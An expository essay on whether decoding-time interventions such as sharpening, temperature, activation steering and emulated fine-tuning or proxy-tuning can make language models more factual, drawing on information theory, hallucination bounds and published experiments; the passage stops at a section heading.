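# Can decoding-time interventions make a language model more factual than its pretraining allows?

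## What is a decoding-time intervention, and when has a model stored a fact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. After training on a very large body of text, it can complete sentences, answer questions and state many facts without looking anything up. It produces falsehoods just as fluently. Decoding is the step that turns its predictions into sentences, and whoever runs the model can change the rules for this step without retraining the model. A decoding-time intervention is any change during generation that leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Such interventions can change how words are chosen, alter the network's internal calculations, or add a document to its input.

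Researchers disagree about how much decoding-time interventions can improve factual accuracy. One position builds on a hypothesis tested in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), that knowledge and skills come from pretraining and later training mostly filters them. If so, an intervention that leaves the weights unchanged shouldn't add knowledge either, though it can sharpen a stored fact, suppress a falsehood or withhold an answer. The opposing position is that models store many facts they fail to state, and that the right intervention recovers them. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a decoding method meant to "better surface factual knowledge" without further training or outside documents. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares a fact the model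 never stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact it can't retrieve to a full shelf whose key is lost. Neither position requires decoding to create a fact the model never stored, but they disagree about how many unstated facts the weights hold and whether a change in decoding can recover them.

### From a prompt to a word

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 to 80 in the models Chuang and colleagues used). Each layer revises the vectors and mixes in information from earlier in the text, so the vector at "gig" can come to reflect whose gig it was. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The network computes them afresh for each prompt, using the same weights.

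After the last layer, a component called the vocabulary head converts the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token w with logit s(w),

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Take an invented case: the text so far is "Oasis played their first gig at the", and only three tokens are in play, "Boardwalk" with a logit of 4, "Haçienda" with 3 and "Apollo" with 1. The softmax gives them 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent.

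A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Boardwalk". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten would name the wrong club. Dividing every logit by a number called the temperature changes those probabilities. Temperatures below 1 concentrate them on the top tokens, and temperatures above 1 spread them more evenly. At a temperature of 0.5 "Boardwalk" rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 55 percent. The order of the three clubs never changes, so temperature affects how often a sampled answer is right but cannot make a different club the most probable. Other common rules discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

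The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its reply with "The" (55 percent) or "At" (45 percent). After "The", the most probable continuation is "Haçienda", at 40 percent, while after "At" it is "the Boardwalk", at 90 percent. Greedy decoding returns "The Haçienda", which has a total probability of 22 percent, even though "At the Boardwalk" has 40.5 percent. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason to distrust a single generated answer as evidence of whether a model knows a fact.

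Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge, varied collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz, so it typically needs careful prompting to do a task. Developers then train it further on a much smaller, curated set of instructions and replies, on human preferences between replies, or on a narrow task. This produces a tuned model, such as a chatbot. Meta's Llama-2 family, for instance, includes base and chat models of the same size. Both produce a logit for every token in the same vocabulary, so researchers can add and subtract their logits.

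### What an intervention draws on

Methods can intervene at any of these stages, and surveys tend to sort them by stage. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and groups the methods by what they change: the evidence in the prompt, the token scores, the internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision to answer at all. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates prompting, changes to activations, and decoding algorithms, and uses "decoding" only for procedures that turn a model's output probabilities into text. Both schemes help an engineer decide where to add a method, but sorting methods by the information they use is more useful for working out where a fact came from.

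| What the intervention uses | Example | Where a fact missing from the model's weights could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own logits | Lowering the temperature; comparing the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's | Nowhere |
| A second model's logits | Favouring tokens that a strong model rates more highly than a weak one does | The second model's training |
| The model's activations | Adding a vector to them during generation (activation steering) | The examples behind the vector, if they contain the fact |
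| Extra generated text | Writing out intermediate steps before answering (thinking) | Nowhere, though the model may infer it from other stored facts |
| Outside documents | Searching the web and adding the results to the prompt | The documents |

The two ways of sorting group methods differently. Huang's class of token-score methods reasonably includes both comparing two layers and comparing two models, since each sets one group of scores against another. But comparing layers uses only one network, while comparing models adds a separate network with its own weights and perhaps its own training data. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), includes this distinction in its list of token-level methods, which has a column for anything "extrinsic", meaning a model or solver separate from the one that generates the text.

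Mitchell and colleagues give an example in which a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small tuned model replies with a place, but has not reliably stored the right one. A large base model has stored the right city, but does not keep to the question and might give his year of birth. Adding the two models' scores and subtracting those of a small base model produces the right city in the right form. In a sense, the small model has become more factual than its pretraining allowed, but the city came from the large model's pretraining. We can infer little from such a gain about which facts the small model had stored until we check what the large model contained.

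Activation steering is harder to classify. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods rest on the assumption that the model already contains the information needed for the desired output, which is the lost-key position. But researchers often compute the steering vector from labelled examples, such as true and false answers to a set of questions, and those labels add information that did not come from the model. The labels may indicate which direction in the activations is associated with truth, but they will not supply the name of a Manchester club unless one of the examples included it.

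Extra generated text raises a similar difficulty. When a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft and then answers them, every step draws on the same memory, as Huang points out. Agreement among repeated samples from one model is not independent evidence either, because a model can repeat a misconception consistently. The extra steps can, however, add a different route to the answer or an inference from several stored facts. This applies only to text the model writes itself. Welleck and colleagues note that prompts can add new information, and a hint typed in by a person works more like an outside document.

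Nobody disputes that documents can supply missing facts, though they can also supply wrong ones. If a user asks who holds an office today and the model copies the previous holder's name from a passage, the answer matches the passage but counts as a factual error. The dispute is about interventions that add no new source and instead use the model's own logits, activations, or generated text.

### Three meanings of "the model knows it"

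Claiming that an intervention recovered a stored fact requires a test for storage that does not depend on the intervention. Researchers use at least three such tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

The most lenient test counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it trained on. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, the model receives the opening of an encyclopaedia article on the rock band Oasis, cut off just before the name of a venue: "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". The correct continuation is the Boardwalk club. Tuned models are better at answering questions than at continuing articles, and may continue with something plausible but irrelevant, so a second version keeps the same opening and ends with a direct question. The model responds eight times to each version. Its grade on each is c/(c + i), where c is the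 number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones, and it passes with a grade above 0.5 on either version. The test excludes thinking, because a model that reasons its way to an answer has not shown that it had already stored the answer.

Passing the test is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, as long as the lead-in does not make the answer guessable, and Calderon and colleagues select their facts with that in mind. Failing is weaker evidence that the fact is not stored, because the training data may have included it in another document with different wording. They also acknowledge that their tasks can miss an encoded fact.

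In the everyday, more demanding sense, a model knows a fact if it states the answer when asked. In the Oasis example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" follows the order of the original sentence, from band to venue, while "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" reverses it. A model may complete the original sentence and still miss the reversed question, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. If tested only on the reversed question, such a model would appear never to have seen the fact.

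Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if its grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four questions, two in each direction with different phrasings. Calderon and Yona's (2026) summary of the same study, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, defines recall as knowing an encoded fact. The test for knowing is deliberately stricter than the test for encoding, because one success in any primed context shows that the fact is stored, while robust knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. A model that reliably answers three of the four questions but fails one therefore counts as not knowing the fact, so some of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions.

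Between reproduction and statement lies ranking. Gekhman and colleagues leave aside which answer the model happens to generate, and look at how it scores a whole set of candidates. For one question, they pair every correct answer in the set with every plausible incorrect one and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

If the candidates are two correct wordings, "the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk club", and three wrong clubs, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If one wrong club outscores one of the correct wordings and the other five pairs are ranked correctly, K is 5/6. Perfect knowledge means K = 1 for every phrasing of the question.

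The result depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when the prompt proposes it. An internal score can also use the activations, typically through a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from them whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external one. They require that the probe's training leave out the fact under test, since the probe could otherwise have learned the fact itself. The result also depends on the choice of wrong answers, since ranking the Boardwalk above another Manchester club takes more knowledge than ranking it above a stadium in another country. Even a model that ranks the answers perfectly may never produce the correct one unaided, just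 as a person may pick out a name from a list after failing to think of it.

Whether decoding can take a model beyond its pretraining therefore depends on the baseline. An intervention with no outside source has little room to go beyond everything the weights encode, except through inference or luck. It may have a great deal of room to improve on what the model states under greedy decoding, but only experiments can show how much of that improvement a given method achieves.

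### Four outcomes

Experiments observe a model's replies, which can be sorted into four outcomes. A correct answer is right, and the model had stored the fact. In a wrong answer, the model asserts something false. In an abstention, it declines to answer. A correct guess without knowledge is right, although the model had not stored the fact. For example, a model that has stored only that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester might name Oasis when asked which famous band first played there, because they are the city's obvious famous band. Calderon and colleagues put such educated guesses in a category called inference without encoding, which also covers reasoning from several other facts. Correct guesses are an even bigger problem in multiple-choice tests, where blind guessing among four options gets a quarter of the answers right.

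Most accuracy scores merge some of these outcomes. The score c/(c + i) ignores abstentions, so a model that answers two questions correctly and declines six scores 100 percent. This matters little when refusals are rare, but some interventions make them common. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and an intervention turns 30 of the wrong answers into abstentions. Huang separates three quantities. Coverage, the share of questions answered, drops from 100 to 70 percent. The error rate among answered questions falls from 50 to about 29 percent, and the error rate among all questions falls from 50 to 20 percent. A user who prefers no answer to a false one is better off, but the number of correct answers is still 50, so the intervention has not helped the model recall any fact it had previously failed to recall.

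## Why might no decoding rule be able to add facts?

The argument that no decoding rule can add facts applies the data-processing inequality to language models. By this theorem from information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else.

1. A decoding rule computes its output from the weights, the prompt, some random numbers and whatever else its designer supplies, such as a document or a second model.
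2. The random numbers have no connection to the world, so they carry no information about it.
3. A fact can therefore affect the output only by having affected one of the other inputs.
4. It follows that the output cannot carry more information about the world than those inputs do together.
5. If the designer supplies nothing else and the prompt gives nothing away, the weights are the only source, and training fixed them before decoding began.

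Let F be a fact, S the inputs and A the answer. Step 3 means that they form a chain, F → S → A, and for any such chain

I(F; A) ≤ I(F; S).

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one date out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If the inputs reveal only that the date falls in a certain 30-day month, they supply 3.6 of those bits, and no processing of those inputs can supply the other 4.9.

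The list of inputs has to be complete, so it must include the decoding rule's own code. That code could contain facts, such as a table of birthdays, which would make the rule a small document store.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the inequality to each link between prompt and output, and to anything computed from the output afterwards, such as a short answer extracted from a long reply. It treats the trained model as fixed and measures how far the prompt determines the answer. The dispute over decoding is about what the weights contain, so applying the inequality there means also counting the weights as a source of information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to models retrained on their own output and concludes that each round can only inherit information from the round before, unless outside data or a check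 against the truth enters the loop.

### An unknown birthday

Suppose a lottery assigns everyone a birthday, with all 365 dates equally likely, and the training text never mentions a certain woman. A user asks the model for her birthday. Whatever the decoding rule, it gives each date d with some probability q(d). Nothing in its inputs depends on her real birthday, so the chance of a correct answer is

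Σ q(d) × 1/365 = 1/365,

since the q(d) add up to 1. Greedy decoding gives the same date every time, sampling gives different ones, and a vote over a thousand samples returns the model's favourite. All three have a 0.27 percent chance of being right. Across 3,650 such people, any rule that always answers can expect ten correct dates. It might get 14 on one list, but only by luck.

A rule that replies "I don't know" avoids the other 3,640 expected errors but loses the ten lucky guesses. To avoid refusing every question, the rule needs some sign that the model is unfamiliar with the person. Telling the model to answer only if it knows may not be enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave the open model DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

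Now suppose the training text did mention the woman, and the model gives her real birthday a probability of 5 percent and each of the other 364 dates about 0.26 percent. Sampling finds the right date one time in 20. Greedy decoding raises accuracy twentyfold, to 100 percent, without adding information, because the weights already gave the right date the highest probability.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of change "sharpening", which means shifting a model's output towards the responses that the model itself scores most highly. They accept the objection that self-improvement cannot create information, but argue that a model may lack a way to find its own best answer without much computation. They call such answers "hidden knowledge", using the term more loosely than Gekhman and colleagues, who compare activations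 with output probabilities.

In Huang and colleagues' main theory, the score is the log-probability of the complete response. This is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the highest-scoring response among all possible sequences is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method solves every instance. Greedy decoding is a shortcut that can miss the top-scoring response. In the Oasis example, it returned the Haçienda at 22 percent instead of the Boardwalk at 40.5 percent. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the top-scoring response whenever a single response has more than half of the total probability. Their formal target is slightly more general, requiring a sharpened model to put at least 1 − δ of its probability on the top-scoring response for all but a fraction ε of prompts.

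One way to approach that target is best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete responses and keeps the most probable. Ten draws would miss the Boardwalk answer only about once in 180 tries. If the top response had a probability of just 1 percent, 50 draws would miss it about 60 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues capture the difference in a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(top response),

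which is the average number of draws needed for the top response to appear, about 2.5 in the first case and 100 in the second. They then prove a lower bound on the cost of producing a sharpened model. In the worst case, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε))),

where |Π| is the number of models that the base model might be. An answer can thus be the model's own favourite and still be very expensive to find by sampling.

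The bound applies to methods that can only sample responses and see their probabilities, so it doesn't cover methods that read activations. Huang and colleagues also show that an algorithm that actively explores possible responses can avoid the dependence on C if the class of models has enough structure.

For factual accuracy, the assumption that the most probable response is a good one matters more. Suppose a model gives the Haçienda 60 percent and the Boardwalk, the correct answer, 40 percent. Ordinary sampling is right four times in ten. Perfect sharpening is never right in this case, because it always picks the most probable answer, even when that answer is a popular mistake.

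Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved at least one model on every task but made some combinations worse. They attribute the worse results to weak models, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and to a bias towards short responses that skipped useful reasoning. Most of the tasks were mathematics or logic puzzles, so the results bear only indirectly on recall of facts. The models nearly always produced a correct answer at least once in 50 tries, but random guessing would also do that on a four-option question.

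Later work on sharpening also emphasizes reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that approximates sampling from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results. At α = 2, the Boardwalk answer would go from 1.8 times as probable as the Haçienda answer to 3.4 times. With no further training, base models using this algorithm matched, and sometimes beat, versions trained by reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the gains depend on the model already being fairly good at the task. Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker model, solved 43.6 percent of a set of mathematics problems with a more faithful approximation of the power distribution and 46.6 percent with a cruder one. Stronger sharpening lowered the share of problems that the model solved at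 least once in several attempts, but mild sharpening, at α = 1.5, raised it, which is some evidence that right answers were present but rarely sampled.

### Facts that appear only once

The theory of sharpening takes a model's probabilities as given. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, ask what those probabilities must look like after successful pretraining. They consider arbitrary facts, which follow no rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document states at most one such fact and that every stated fact is true.

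The argument depends on an estimate of how often a new document would state a fact absent from the training data. If one training document is removed at random, the chance that its fact appears in none of the others is the share of documents whose fact occurs exactly once. If that share is 20 percent, about 20 percent of new documents should contain an unseen fact. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

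A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text: among statements to which it gives the same probability, the average frequency equals that probability. Such a model must devote about 20 percent of its output to unseen statements. It has no means of telling the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20 percent is false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

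rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where M is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents, n. Miscalibration measures the model's distance from calibration, and e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than M, so the bound could not be much stronger.

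The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much the data is missing. A model may still get those facts right, since it may have memorised all of them.

Birthdays fit this version of the theorem badly. With 364 false dates for each true one, the third term at 99 percent confidence is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which cancels almost any value of M. Once the text has given someone's birthday, the other 364 dates for that person are also certainly false, so unseen statements are no longer equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues prove a version that handles questions, birthdays and "I don't know". With probability at least 99 percent,

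error rate ≥ M − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where N is the number of training examples, M is now the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer, and miscalibration is a simpler measure than before. With a billion examples and M at 20 percent, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. A calibrated model would then be wrong at least 19 percent of the time.

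Both theorems assume error-free training data drawn independently from an unchanging world. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though they prove a weaker bound that relaxes this assumption. The results do not apply to systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. They also give no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala include references to books and articles among these facts, and suggest that models may invent references for other reasons, such as too little capacity.

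Calibration is the assumption that matters most for decoding. The bound applies to text sampled faithfully from a calibrated model. Greedy decoding, a low temperature and a policy of refusing to answer each change the distribution of the output, so decoding can reduce errors without contradicting either theorem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never make an error.

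Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under similar assumptions any model that still asserts unseen statements will almost certainly produce some false ones. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates it on one, that one is almost surely false. Only a model that asserts nothing beyond its training statements avoids error completely. For arbitrary facts missing from the training data, then, a decoding rule can at most keep the model from guessing.

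### Where the argument stops

The inequality limits an answer's information to what the inputs contain, and a model's current answer may be far below that limit. A model that always gives the day after a person's real birthday is never right, but its answers carry all 8.5 bits of information about the birthday. A rule that subtracts a day would raise its accuracy from zero to 100 percent without adding any information about birthdays. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the general point that the inequality sets an upper limit, and that different procedures with limited computing time can reach different parts of the information within it.

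Somebody does have to find out that the rule should subtract a day, and a few known birthdays would be enough. Those birthdays are an additional input, just as the labelled examples behind a probe or steering vector are. For an extra input E, the limit rises by the information that E contains about the fact and the weights W do not:

I(F; W, E) = I(F; W) + I(F; E | W).

A second model or a document store can raise the limit in the same way, and Majumdar treats retrieved documents as context that the original prompt lacked. But the size of an accuracy gain is a poor guide to how much information came from outside. If a researcher uses labelled questions to choose the best of 32 layers for an intervention, that choice conveys at most five bits, less than it takes to specify one birthday. If the intervention at that layer then corrects hundreds of answers to a thousand new questions, most of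 the information must have come from the weights.

Computation can also produce statements that never appeared in training. If a model has stored that Ben was born on 3 March and that Anna's birthday is the day after his, it can work out that Anna's is 4 March, even if no document gave the date. The inequality still holds, because the two premises already determined the answer. Anna's birthday is also not an arbitrary fact in Kalai and Vempala's sense, since the training data make one unseen date far more plausible than the rest.

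Mutual information ignores the work of getting from premises to conclusion. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that includes it. They fix a set V of prediction methods that an observer is able to use, and define the usable information in X about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where each H_V is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any method in V can achieve, first without X and then with it. An encrypted message may determine an enemy's plans completely and still be useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it raises the usable information from almost nothing, although the mutual information stays the same. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop a related measure and give the example of mathematicians, who derive new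 knowledge from axioms without any outside information. Whether decoding can "add facts" therefore depends partly on whether a derived conclusion counts as a new fact. For a user who wants Anna's birthday, it surely does.

### Two claims to test

The position that decoding cannot improve on pretraining combines two claims, and the inequality supports only one of them.

The strong claim is that a decoding rule adds no information about the world beyond what its inputs contain. This is a theorem, so an experiment can only test whether the list of inputs is complete. For example, a researcher could assign random birthdays to invented people after training had ended, then ask the model for those birthdays. If a rule did reliably better than 1 in 365, the researcher should look for a leak, such as test answers in the prompt or the tuning data.

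The empirical claim is that decoding recovers little beyond the answers a model already gives. No theorem settles this, because it depends on how much knowledge the weights of real models contain and how much of it ordinary decoding misses. A method would refute the claim if, without an outside source, it corrected many wrong answers about facts that an independent test shows the model has stored, and did not make a similar number of right answers wrong. Calderon and colleagues identify recall, rather than storage, as the main bottleneck. If they are right, models store many facts that they fail to recall. A change in decoding might still fail to recover those facts, since a model can learn a fact in a form that ordinary questions do not bring out.

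## What does combining tuned and untuned models show about where facts come from?

Most people use tuned models. When one fails to state a fact, one possible explanation is that it never learned the fact in pretraining. Another is that tuning erased the fact or made it harder to state. Researchers can use logit arithmetic to distinguish between these explanations by combining the pretraining of one model with the tuning of another and checking whether the correct answers depend on the pretraining or the tuning.

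### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues start from an identity. Let B be a base model and T its tuned version. For any prompt x and complete response y,

T(y | x) = B(y | x) × [T(y | x) / B(y | x)].

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for responses that tuning made more probable and below 1 for the rest. To give it a meaning, they treat tuning as reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward r(x, y) for each response and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

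average of r(x, y) − β × KL(T ‖ B),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far T's probabilities have moved from B's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

T(y | x) = B(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The argument also runs backwards: every tuned model is the best solution for the reward β log(T/B), however its developers actually trained it. The ratio can therefore stand for everything that tuning taught.

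The next step is to apply a small model's ratio to a large base model. With subscripts for large and small,

P(y | x) ∝ B_L(y | x) × T_S(y | x) / B_S(y | x).

Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning, because it imitates tuning the large model without changing its weights. Turning the right-hand side into exact probabilities would require a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible. They therefore apply the formula one token at a time:

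p(w) = B_L(w) × [T_S(w)/B_S(w)] / Σ B_L(v) × [T_S(v)/B_S(v)],

where every term depends on the prompt and the text so far, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In logits this is just large base + small tuned − small base. Like greedy decoding, the shortcut cannot look ahead: it uses only each token's own ratio, even if every likely continuation is poor.

Mitchell and colleagues treat the base model's probabilities as the knowledge from pretraining and the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities as the effects of tuning. The algebra allows this interpretation but doesn't show that facts come only from pretraining, because it would hold even if tuning had taught the small model many new facts.

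### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

Yo-Yo Ma, the cellist in Mitchell and colleagues' example, was born in Paris in 1955. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio (tuned/base) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.79 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

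The large base model gives Paris four times the probability of Beijing, while the small tuned model gives them equal probability. Multiplying the first column by the ratios gives 0.017, 0.98 and 0.245, and dividing these by their total of 1.24 gives the last column. Tuning multiplied the probabilities of both cities by the same amount, so Paris remains four times as likely as Beijing and ends at 79 percent.

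Now suppose that tuning also introduced a mistake into the small model, so that it gives 1955, Paris and Beijing probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. The ratios become 0.03, 0.4 and 4.5. The large base model still gives Paris four times the probability of Beijing, but Beijing's ratio is now more than eleven times that of Paris, so Beijing rises to 72 percent and Paris falls to 26 percent.

A mistake the small model picked up in pretraining does no such harm. If the small base model preferred Beijing by four to one (0.60, 0.08, 0.32) and tuning left that preference unchanged (0.02, 0.196, 0.784), the ratio of tuned to base probability is again 2.45 for both cities, and Paris returns to 79 percent. Subtracting the small base model cancels whatever the two small models share, true or false, so only the changes made by tuning affect the result.

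### The 2023 experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three families of open models that were current in 2023: Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion weights, and the large base models had 65 billion in Llama-1, 70 billion in Llama-2 and 180 billion in Falcon. The prompts were 256 everyday requests from a chatbot dataset and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations of science, history and politics. In each family, four systems answered the prompts: the small tuned model, the large tuned model, the large base model with the small models' tuning ratio, and the small base model with the large models' tuning ratio. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each reply and, separately, estimated the chance that a very critical user would be satisfied.

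The large base model combined with the small model's tuning ratio scored nearly 0.7 for factuality, averaged over all model families and both datasets, on a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. Combining the small base model with the large model's tuning ratio mostly improved helpfulness. The large base model seems to have affected only a few points in each reply. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, most tokens had nearly the same probabilities as under the small tuned model alone, but the calorie figure was one of the few that changed.

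This is decent evidence that most of the extra accuracy came from larger-scale pretraining, but not that the small model had stored any of those facts.

The size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4 counted errors and gave no credit for correct statements, so a vague reply could score better than a detailed one. To check GPT-4's accuracy, Mitchell and colleagues asked people to label 100 replies. GPT-4 and the human labellers agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether a reply contained any error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and judged GPT-4 correct in 77 percent of them. Even if GPT-4 was right every time it agreed with the labellers, it would have been right about 91 percent of the time overall. Errors were also rare, at 0.3 per prompt for the combined Llama-2 model, and that figure varied between 0.289 and 0.352 with modest changes to the treatment of improbable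 tokens.

The scale is also a problem because it divides the combination's improvement over the small tuned model by the large tuned model's improvement over the same model. Suppose the small tuned model makes 0.40 errors per reply, the large one 0.30 and the combination 0.33. The combination then scores 0.7. If the large tuned model had made 0.38 errors, the same combination would score 3.5. An average of such ratios can therefore depend heavily on one model family in which the small and large tuned models hardly differ. In the Llama-1 family, the largest tuned model also had only 33 billion weights, about half as many as the base model in the combination, so a score of 1 did not mean that the combination matched a tuned model of the base model's size.

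### Does tuning damage knowledge?

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning, on standard benchmarks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They took the difference between the logits of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat and base models and added it to the logits of the 13- and 70-billion-weight base models. Across five measures, including arithmetic and toxicity, this closed 91 percent of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat version at 13 billion weights, and 88 percent at 70 billion.

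On one measure the combined models did better than the chat models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and there the combined models gave truthful replies 3.2 points more often at the smaller size and 6.5 points more often at the larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that combining models at decoding time may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. Their other results do not support this so well:

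| Test (percent) | 13B combined | 13B directly tuned | 70B combined | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful replies | 90.5 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.4 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA, exact answers | 55.9 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

On the multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, direct tuning scored 4.2 and 9.1 points higher. It also scored higher on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, for which Liu and colleagues tuned the models on trivia questions instead of chat. The small tuned model scored 55.8 percent on TriviaQA by itself. Adding the 13-billion-weight base model raised that score by 0.1 points, and adding the 70-billion-weight model raised it by seven. The TriviaQA result does not refute the suggestion, because damage from chat tuning might not show up in a model tuned for trivia, but a method that preserved knowledge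 better should have had some advantage there.

Caution explains the truthful replies at least as well. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning most increased the probability of openings such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". When they multiplied the tuning difference by increasing factors, up to 2, truthfulness kept rising, but the share of informative replies peaked at a factor of 0.4 and then fell. They attribute that decline partly to more frequent refusals, which the benchmark counts as truthful.

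*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of proxy-tuning that had no large base model to draw on. It combined three versions of one 8-billion-weight model (the base, an instruction-tuned version and a version with further preference and reinforcement training) by computing best + (best − worst). This scored 2.76 on TruthfulQA, against 29.01 for the fully tuned model alone. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, it scored 22.50 against 31.20. If the base model is the worst of the three, the formula doubles the effect of tuning, including any mistakes it introduced. For example, if tuning raised the probability of a wrong answer from 20 to 40 percent and left the right answer at 40, the formula would make the wrong answer twice as probable as the right one. A TruthfulQA score near 3 on multiple-choice questions is also far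 worse than guessing, which suggests that many replies never named an option. These results are a good reason not to exaggerate a tuning difference, but they are little evidence about adding one to a larger base model.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) comes closer to a modern repeat of the original experiment. Proxy-tuning normally needs models with the same vocabulary, but this paper avoids that requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit of stored text that is usually one English letter. The paper took the change that tuning made in the predictions of OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and applied it to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, the large base model scored 27.8 percent, the small tuned model 35.2 percent, and the combination 59.5 percent.

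A small model that gets two-thirds of the exam wrong is unlikely to have supplied most of those extra answers. The larger model probably had much of the necessary knowledge but could not turn it into answers in the required form. However, a base model answering without any examples in its prompt is a weak baseline. The models also wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning.

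### Facts carried by the tuning difference

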